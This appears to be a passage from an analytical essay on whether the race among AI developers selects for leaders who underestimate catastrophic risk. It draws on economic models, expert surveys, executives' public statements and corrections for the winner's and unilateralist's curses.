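| Underestimates the risk | 8% | 0 | 10% | 100% | 8% | 10% | Yes |
| Tolerates more risk | 20% | 0 | 25% | 100% | 20% | 25% | Yes |
| Bears less of the loss | 20% | 0 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 25% | Yes |
| Distrusts its rival | 20% | 12% | 10% | 100% | 8% | 10% | Yes |

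For each of the four that release, the added risk is 80 per cent of the limit. If investment also depends on that ratio, all four will invest the same amount, and nobody could tell them apart by their actions.

These developers would act differently from one another only if something changed. The developer that underestimates the risk would stop if it learned the true risk. The one that bears 40 per cent of the loss would stop if the law made it bear the full loss, and the one that distrusts its rival would stop if the rival credibly promised to hold back. None of these changes would stop the developer with the higher tolerance for risk.

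The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar decision when some of them feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk. Compton later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely and suggests that 1 per cent might have been more realistic. If so, Compton tolerated very little risk but relied on an estimate that was too low by a factor of more than 3,000, and the test went ahead just as it would have under a reckless leader with an accurate estimate.

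The winner's curse applies to errors in estimating risk, not to differences in how much risk developers tolerate. People sometimes describe the selection argument as saying that the least risk-averse developers will lead, but strictly, "least risk-averse" refers only to tolerance.

Developers that underestimate the risk and developers that tolerate it also differ in what they can learn from being first. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, describe firms that compete to invest first in a project that is either good or bad for all of them. Each firm runs its own tests, which can expose a bad project but never prove that a project is good. A firm that finds the project is bad drops out, often without telling anyone. Being first is therefore some evidence that the project is bad, because rivals may have dropped out after finding a problem.

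Suppose there are two such firms, the project has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and each firm's tests so far would have exposed half of all bad projects. A firm that has found nothing wrong should estimate a 67 per cent chance that the project is good. If both firms planned to invest today, with a coin toss to settle a tie, the firm that wins should lower its estimate to 57 per cent. Rational firms allow for this by testing longer before they invest, which is a reason to doubt premise 4. But a developer that leads only because it tolerates more risk has no such error to correct, because its rivals saw the same risk and were less willing to take it.

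Bearing only part of the loss can also lead a developer to take more risk, even if it judges the risk correctly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider a firm that earns a profit of 1 if its system is safe and pays a liability of *L* if it is not. If the firm cannot test the system first, it releases the system when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + *L*). The socially optimal limit on that chance also accounts for the benefit to consumers, *C*, and the full harm, *D*, so it is (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + *D*).

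If consumers gain as much as the firm does and the harm is 40 times the firm's profit, releasing the system benefits society only if the risk is below 4.8 per cent. A firm liable for half the harm would choose the same limit, because it also receives half the benefit. But a firm liable for a tenth of the harm would release the system at any risk below 20 per cent. Competition between firms with different liabilities would tend to favour those liable for the smallest share of the harm, even if every firm estimated the risk correctly.

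### Confidence in one's own safety

A developer that distrusts its rivals may be making an error even if it takes catastrophe very seriously. Let *a* be how much safer it thinks its own system is than a rival's, so that *q*′ = *q* + *a*. The added risk in the decision rule then becomes

(1 − *h*)*q* − *ha*

If no rival is close, *h* is 0 and only the developer's estimate of its own system's risk matters. If a rival is certain to release a system, *h* is 1 and all that matters is how risky the developer thinks its own system is compared with the rival's. So the more likely a rival's release seems, the more competition selects for developers that think they are safer than everyone else.

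Suppose five developers are equally safe, and each estimates its safety advantage over the others with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the most confident developer will on average think it is about 5.8 points safer than its rivals. If confidence determines who leads, that developer will lead because of its error.

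This developer may still have a high estimate of the overall risk. If the true risk is 20 per cent for every system, it might put the risk at 30 per cent for a rival's system and about 24 per cent for its own. It overestimates both and could sincerely warn the public about them, yet it leads because it underestimates its own system's risk relative to its rivals'. To detect this error, one would have to ask each developer separately about its own systems and its rivals', not only how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

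Some developers may be safer than others. If their true advantages also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the most confident of five developers would think itself about 8.2 points safer than average, and roughly half of that advantage would be real. Competition would then produce a leader that was safer than average but still overconfident.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the extra incentive created by this belief the "saviour premium" and interprets public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of it. The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the developer's believed advantage in the probability of avoiding one. If the loss would be ten times the value of the prize, an imagined advantage of 5.8 percentage points adds 58 per cent of the prize's value to the apparent gain from leading. If the loss would be 100 times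 the value of the prize, the same error adds nearly six times the prize's value.

### When everyone matches the boldest

Competition can hide even large differences in boldness between developers. In Polborn's model, two or more players develop versions of the same dangerous technology, and each decides how loosely to restrict its own. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The players agree about how likely each level is to be too loose, and differ only in how much they value winning.

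The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that any player chooses. A stricter player can loosen its restrictions to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. That level is stable only if no player wants to loosen its restrictions further. Because the player that values winning most is the most tempted to do so, the other players' preferences make no difference.

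Polborn gives a formula for the case where risk rises in proportion to looseness. Suppose there are two players, and either would win 57 per cent of the time if it had 10 per cent more power than the other. If both value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the safest stable level of looseness carries a 6.7 per cent risk. If one of them values winning five times as much, the risk rises to 23 per cent, and the other player loosens its restrictions to match.

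The risk also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If a player with 10 per cent more power would win about 95 per cent of the time, even the original pair would accept a 42 per cent risk. These figures are for the safest stable outcomes. Both players abandoning all restrictions is always stable too, because neither can reduce the risk by keeping its own restrictions once its rival has none.

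In this model the boldest player sets the pace. All the players are equally powerful, so chance decides who wins, and the winner is no bolder on average than the losers. Premise 3 therefore fails, but everyone still faces the risk that the boldest player was willing to take. Someone who compared the leader's conduct with its rivals' would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that boldness had no effect.

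Polborn's players differ in how much risk they tolerate, but much the same would happen if they differed in how much risk they estimate. When risks are small, halving a player's risk estimate affects its choice about as much as doubling the value it places on winning. Players with higher estimates would still match the boldest player, because staying more cautious would not make them any safer.

The result depends, however, on loosening restrictions being free. Polborn finds that when players also choose how much to invest in the technology, those who value winning much less than the boldest player does may invest less. AI developers choose both their restrictions and their investment, so they might converge on similar safety standards but still spend very different amounts. The selection argument would then apply better to investment than to safety precautions.

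### When the shared loss cancels out

The objection to premise 2 from *Strategic Preemption*, that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race, depends on the paper's assumptions. There are two players, one of them will deploy if the other does not, and a catastrophe costs both the same amount, *D*, whoever causes it. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying and *p* the chance that the system is safe. If second place is worth nothing, the expected payoffs are

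Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so leading is better whenever *pV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. In the decision rule above, this is the case where *h* is 1 and the two systems are equally dangerous, so releasing adds nothing to the risk.

Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. A player will race for any prize worth more than $25 billion, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than $275 billion. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the top of the range rises to $525 billion while the bottom stays at $25 billion.

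The players' risk estimates do not cancel out completely, though, because the prize is worth having only if the system is safe. With the same $20 billion cost, a developer that puts the risk at 8 per cent races for any prize above $21.7 billion, while one that puts it at 32 per cent needs a prize above $29.4 billion. If the prize falls between those figures, only the more optimistic developer races, as premise 2 predicts. If both expect a prize worth trillions, both race, so selection for low risk estimates would be weak or absent, but selection for confidence in one's own safety would remain.

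*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, reaches a related conclusion about firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets firms continue to race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. A firm may therefore invest heavily even if it believes that success would be a bad bet. It may also sincerely want regulation, because rules that bind every firm would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Heavy investment is then poor evidence that a firm thinks the risk is low.

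The number of competitors can affect the risk even without any selection of leaders who underestimate it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the risk rises with more competitors. In Polborn's earlier model, the risk is highest with two players, as long as neither values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, because slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals.

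### When a higher risk slows the race

The cancellation in *Strategic Preemption* depends on a rival going ahead whatever the other player does. If one developer's restraint can lead another to hold back, the size of the risk matters again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race always ends by the time the extra profit from further progress no longer justifies the danger. That point comes earlier when the risk is higher.

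This result depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, and news of a stop arrives late, both may race until disaster is certain. Being too pessimistic about each other is enough to cause this, even if neither firm underestimates the danger of the technology.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms face no risk as long as their capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. In the type of equilibrium the paper mainly studies, firms race if the danger beyond that point is low, move at a slower, safer pace if it is high, and may do either if it is in between.

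For example, suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research. In the model, both firms have the same estimate of this risk. But if one put it at 3 per cent and the other at 7, the first would prefer a race and the second a joint slowdown, much as premise 2 assumes.

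A high enough risk deters early release in Choi and colleagues' model too. In the model, two firms can release their systems immediately or test them first, and the firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later. Suppose both firms know their systems have a 25 per cent chance of being unsafe, the liability is four times the profit, and testing would always reveal any danger. Immediate release would lose an average of 0.25 times the profit, so the firms would do best if both waited. If the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and later profits count as much as early ones, the outcome depends on how much of the market the first mover would keep.

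| First mover's later market share | Gain from moving first | What the firms do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.075 | Both wait |
| 80% | 0.225 | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 90% | 0.30 | Both release |

In the last row, both firms release too early although neither has underestimated the risk or prefers to gamble. Firms can also release later than would be best for them jointly. If tests are unreliable and the two systems are likely to share the same flaws, each firm has a reason to let the other release first and learn from the result. A developer that sees its rivals holding back therefore cannot assume that they think the risk is high, because they may be waiting to see what happens when it releases its own system.

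Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm, so their account of delay fits a serious but limited accident much better than an irreversible catastrophe.

Being behind in the race can also make a developer bolder. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that have the same view of the danger and choose between pausing and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think that losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. But at some intermediate levels of concern, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

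In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found some evidence of racing despite the risk among 338 participants. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants' risk preferences, measured separately, did not significantly predict how often they chose the unsafe move, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

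Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. These findings need confirmation because they come from exploratory analyses that the experimenters ran after their original predictions failed. The experimenters also told participants the maximum risk and made setbacks private, so the experiment could not test errors in estimating risk or a shared catastrophe. But it suggests that the people who take the most risks in a race are not necessarily those with the greatest general taste for risk. Winners still tended to make more unsafe moves than losers, as premise 3 implies.

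## Do leading developers hold lower risk estimates?

If the argument is right, the leaders of the top AI companies should give lower estimates of catastrophe risk than other experts who know as much about AI. Within the industry, the leaders of the companies furthest ahead should tend to give the lowest estimates. Public statements are a rough test of both predictions, and at first sight both fail. The chief executives of several frontier companies warn about extinction, while the heads of some larger technology companies have dismissed the risk.

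### What the heads of AI companies have said

Few of these executives have given a numerical estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The interviewer had asked for his *p(doom)*, industry shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to the same source, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as 10 to 30 per cent.

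Google DeepMind's leaders give vaguer estimates. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, calls the risk "non-zero" but dismisses exact percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess. Shane Legg, a co-founder, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of AI reaching roughly human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

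Sam Altman of OpenAI has not given a percentage either, but he spoke of "unknown waters" to Axios for *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The fullest collection of statements from the larger technology companies is a freelance journalist's December 2024 post in The Obsolete Newsletter. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer statement from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

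| Person and company | Date | Statement | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | p(doom) as high as 20% | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | The Obsolete Newsletter |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | Axios |
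| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Fortune |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | Optimistic, but the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" | Axios |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2024 | Nothing the field will work on in the next year comes near existential risk | The Obsolete Newsletter |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" | The Obsolete Newsletter |
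| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030 | Hong |

Huang's view says little about which developers lead, because Nvidia sells chips to many of them and profits whoever is ahead.

### Comparison with other experts

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and several colleagues ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. One of its several questions about extinction, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results as coming soon.

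Two forecasting projects asked about more specific events. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the forecasts that AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, made in a 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues started the second project, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in 2025 with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

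| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
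| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same, by 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | The same, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

Amodei's 25 per cent is five times the median researcher's estimate and higher than every figure in the table. It is less unusual than these comparisons suggest, because researchers disagree so much. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Amodei's estimate is also for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes less bad than extinction.

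Huang, by contrast, is closer to the experts than the headlines suggest. Exactly zero is too low, but his estimate was for 2030, and the median panel member puts the risk by then at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. The person furthest from the panel is Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a frontier developer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. That is at least twice the panel's rapid-progress figure for 2050, even though extinction is worse than the event the panel was estimating and his deadline is earlier.

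So the first prediction fails if the comparison is with AI researchers in general, but the result depends on the comparison group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, at 46 per cent and Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95. Amodei looks optimistic next to them, but not next to Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) or Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20), two pioneers of the field who now warn about it. People who choose to study AI risk were probably more worried about it to begin with. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of Grace's question was between 40 and 60 per cent.

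The surveys have their own problems. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that Grace's questions were framed around existential risk. The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count, so the result is less alarming than it looks beside the forecasting panel's 1 per cent.

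### The founders who warned of extinction

The evidence fits the second prediction less well than the first. By late 2024, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and Musk had been warning about it for about a decade. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, who had far more money, mostly dismissed the idea. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "overhyped" in 2018. One exception was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If low risk estimates put companies in front, Meta should have been ahead of Anthropic, but it was behind.

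In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A developer that led because it underestimated the risk would be unlikely to delay training for those reasons.

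If Anthropic is the most worried of five serious contenders and also leads, that refutes the extreme version of the argument, in which the lowest estimate always wins. It is only weak evidence against a moderate version. In the earlier model of the leader's error, a correlation measured how much optimism about risk helped a developer to lead. With five developers, the most worried one never leads if the correlation is 1, leads about 11 per cent of the time if it is 0.3, and leads 20 per cent of the time if it is zero. Anthropic's lead would therefore favour "no effect" over a moderate correlation of 0.3 by a factor of less than two.

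People who think AI will soon match or surpass humans have a reason to start an AI company and a reason to be afraid, while those who doubt it have neither. This may also be why founders who fear AI were among the first to build it. Nadella's remark was about whether AGI would arrive at all, and the forecasting panel's median risk for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. The Obsolete Newsletter similarly describes the founders as people who had long expected AI to be a huge deal, with nearly boundless upside and downside.

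If so, the estimates in the table combine the belief that AI will be powerful, which raises p(doom), with the belief that powerful AI will be easy to control, which lowers it. Both beliefs encourage investment. The selection argument is mainly about the second belief, so the relevant number is the risk of catastrophe *if* someone builds AGI. Legg's old estimate has roughly this form, but the chief executives' percentages don't. Amodei may be more worried than Nadella overall and yet more optimistic than most people who take AGI as seriously as he does.

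Competition could also have selected for leaders who are confident in their own safety work, even if they think the overall risk is high. There are hints of such confidence. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called AI a risk "that if we all work together we can address", in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum. Altman has said that AI will be smart enough to solve the problems it creates, including the danger to humanity's survival, according to Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic*. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI company heads tend to have a pet theory for why the problem will not be hard for them in particular.

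These hints are weak, and some evidence points the other way. Hubinger, for example, said publicly that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Selection depends on whether Anthropic's leaders think their company is safer than its rivals, and by how much, but none of the heads in the table gave separate figures for their own systems and a rival's.

A simpler explanation is that talent and money matter more than beliefs. Worried founders may attract worried researchers, including some very good ones, as Alexander hoped. These founders also need capital, and much of it came from companies whose leaders were less worried, such as Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest early backer, and Amazon, which invested billions in Anthropic. The selection effect might therefore work through investors. A cautious founder with an optimistic backer can still reach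 the frontier, so looking only at founders' risk estimates would leave out those of their backers.

Some leaders may be willing to build AI even if they think the risk is high. Musk said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Several people have told journalists that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could replace humanity and regards objections to this as sentimental.

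I would not read much into the training delay either way.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A developer with a lead can also pause more easily than one that has fallen behind.

### Evidence on who enters and who takes risks

Studies of other people's choices give some indirect evidence. In a collection of public predictions, AI Impacts found that AGI researchers had timelines two decades shorter than those of other AI researchers. The sample from 2000 onwards is small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everyone else. By the reasoning above, expecting fast progress would raise people's risk estimates, so the gap does not support the winner's curse argument and may help to explain why some founders warn of extinction.

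Experiments that the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published in 1999 more closely resembled the decision to start a company. In each round, participants chose whether to enter a market with room for a set number of businesses. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the market had room for four, total profit fell to zero when nine entered. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others.

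When skill decided the ranking, more people entered and profits fell. Participants predicted the number of entrants fairly well but thought they would beat them. The effect was larger among participants who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

This is good evidence that markets can attract overconfident people, though the participants misjudged their own ability rather than a danger everyone shares. The closest parallel in AI is a founder who believes existing developers are careless and a new company would do better. If several founders believe this, most of them must be wrong about being the safest.

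In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, every participant knew the maximum risk, so their unsafe choices seem to reflect their position in the race rather than different beliefs about risk. The odds that a participant would choose an unsafe move were almost twice as high after their opponent had made one. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of choosing an unsafe move by about a quarter.

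That second result is fragile. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, a lead, if anything, made another unsafe move more likely. First moves also predicted later ones, which suggests that some participants were bolder from the start.

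In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and found that the effect of being ahead or behind varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their play is a poor guide to how companies behave.

If a developer's position in the race does affect how much risk it takes, leaders may be more cautious than laggards simply because they are ahead. Risk estimates could then seem unrelated to conduct, or developers with lower estimates could act more cautiously, even if those estimates had helped determine who entered the race.

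### Why public statements settle so little

Executives have reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk they see. Huang says those who warn of doom must have "ulterior reasons" and want relief from existing laws. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But if fear were good for business, more technology executives would presumably spread it. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly out of concern about what lawmakers would think.

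Some executives may be more worried than they admit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many of them use sensible-sounding phrases with the press but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Fortune reports that Anthropic listed the end of humanity among the risk factors in its October 2026 share-sale filing, but this doesn't show what its executives believe, because companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

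Leaders' statements about AI risk also change as their companies grow. In June 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". By 2023 he expected "the best world ever", and his 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he joined calls for a slowdown. Amodei published a long essay in 2024 about how well things could go and gave the 25 per cent figure a year later. In January 2026 he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness, according to Semafor.

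Success may have made these executives more optimistic, or investors and lawyers may have made them more careful about what they said. Either would lower their public risk estimates, even if low estimates had not helped them become leaders. Later evidence of danger could also raise their estimates and hide an initial selection effect.

One pattern in the public statements fits premise 2. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that in September 2026 leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen. Developers who release their models more freely may therefore be less concerned about risk, even if leading developers are not. But open-weight developers also have commercial reasons to oppose rules that would restrict them.

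### Data that could decide it

The best evidence would be confidential estimates of catastrophe risk recorded before the money was spent. An independent body could ask founders, boards and major investors for their estimates whenever they considered a large commitment to AI, and keep the answers sealed for several years. It would have to include people who decided against investing, since the argument predicts that their estimates would be higher than those of people who invested.

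Everyone would need to answer the same questions. How likely is a catastrophe of a stated size, by a stated date, if someone builds AGI? How likely is it if your company builds it first, and if your closest rival does? How much risk would you accept? The answers would make it possible to tell low risk estimates apart from confidence in one's own company and from willingness to accept risk. The public statements don't distinguish these.

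There are too few frontier developers to test the whole argument this way. A researcher would need about 85 developers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 29 even for a correlation of 0.5. But investment decisions are much more numerous than frontier developers, so premise 2 is easier to test than premise 3. If investors with lower estimates did not go on to commit more money, premise 2 would be false and the argument would fail, whoever ended up in the lead.

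A laboratory test would be cheaper. An experimenter could run a race like Fernández Domingos and Han's but give each participant a different noisy clue about a risk they all shared. Participants would write down their estimates of the risk before each move, and everyone would lose their winnings if a disaster occurred. The experimenter would know the true risk, so they could check whether winners had underestimated it and whether they had done so before taking the lead.

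## What one developer can correct alone

A developer can allow for the selection effect without seeing its rivals' estimates. If the developer with the lowest risk estimate takes the lead, it will lead only when every rival's estimate is higher than its own. It can therefore work out how large the risk would be if every rival's estimate were higher, and act on that figure. Bidders reason the same way when they bid below their own estimate of what a prize is worth, and most large oil companies seem to have learned to do this.

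### Assuming that one's own estimate is the lowest

Take again the five developers who estimate one shared risk. True risks average 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developers' errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points. Developer A's estimate is 8 per cent, which ordinary shrinkage raises to 14. To include what it would learn from leading, A should weight each possible true risk *r* by

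P(*r*) × *f*(*x* − *r*) × [1 − *F*(*x* − *r*)]ⁿ⁻¹

Here *x* is A's estimate, P(*r*) is how likely a risk of *r* seemed beforehand, and *f*(*x* − *r*) is how likely an error of *x* − *r* is. The last term is the chance that all *n* − 1 rivals have higher estimates than A. Shrinkage uses only the first two terms.

If the true risk were 8 per cent, each rival would have an even chance of making a higher estimate than A. All four would do so only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if the true risk were 20 per cent. The last term therefore gives more weight to higher risks, and A's corrected estimate is 19.5 per cent.

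If all five developers correct their estimates this way, the most optimistic one still leads, but its corrected estimate is right on average. Premise 4 is then false, so the argument fails. However, the formula assumes that the developer with the lowest estimate always leads. A developer that leads mainly because it secured chips early should correct by much less.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same idea to initiatives that any one agent can start alone. An agent's decision matters only if everyone else would hold back, so it should ask what the initiative is worth on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. (The formula in Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 working paper averages over every estimate the agent might have had. That average is 1/*N* whatever the initiative is worth, so an agent has to put in its own estimate to learn anything.)

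In practice, each agent can follow a simple rule, which is to act only if its estimate is above some threshold *T*. Suppose the values of possible initiatives follow a standard normal distribution, and so do the errors. The best threshold for *N* agents is the *T* that maximises

∫ *V* φ(*V*) [1 − (1 − Φ(*V* − *T*))ᴺ] d*V*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one agent acts when the true value is *V*. A single agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to about 1, which is one standard deviation of the error.

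| Agents | Best threshold | Harmful initiative (*V* = −1) goes ahead, no correction | Harmful initiative goes ahead, with threshold | Good initiative (*V* = +1) missed, with threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 6% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, the correction works very well. Adding agents even improves the result, because a large group is more likely to include someone with strong evidence for a good initiative.

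### Why the careful cannot simply hold back

The threshold is the best rule only if everyone follows it. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* shows what goes wrong when agents try to work out the correction one at a time. In its model, an initiative is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each agent gets a favourable or unfavourable signal, and all of them want the same outcome.

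Suppose there are 15 agents, their signals are right 75 per cent of the time, and acting wrongly is as bad as wrongly holding back. One agent gets a favourable signal. If the other 14 all follow their own signals, its decision matters only when all 14 signals were unfavourable. In that case the initiative has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being good, so the agent should hold back.

But the other agents can reason this way too. If they all hold back whatever their signals, the agent can't learn anything about those signals from their restraint. It then has only its own signal to go on, which gives a 75 per cent chance that the initiative is good, so it should act. But if everyone acts for that reason, restraint becomes informative again, and the agent should hold back.

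The way out is for each agent with a favourable signal to act only some of the time. The right probability is the one that leaves an agent indifferent, so that if nobody else has acted, the initiative is exactly as likely to be good as harmful. For signals with accuracy *p* and equal costs of error, it is

(*K* − 1) / (*p*(1 + *K*) − 1), where *K* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/(*n* − 1))

With 15 agents and 75 per cent accuracy, it comes to about 15 per cent.

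| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every agent follows its own signal | 99% | Almost never |
| Agents with favourable signals act 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The correction more than halves the chance of a harmful initiative, but the 15 agents are still wrong about 30 per cent of the time, counting both kinds of mistake. That is more often than any one of them would be if it decided alone. Adding more agents hardly changes this. In a very large group, a harmful initiative still goes ahead 42 per cent of the time.

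The thresholds did much better because the agents' estimates could take any value, so one agent could occasionally have overwhelming evidence. Here no signal is more than 75 per cent accurate. AI developers are probably closer to this second case, since it is hard to see how a company could learn enough on its own to be nearly certain that a new kind of system was safe.

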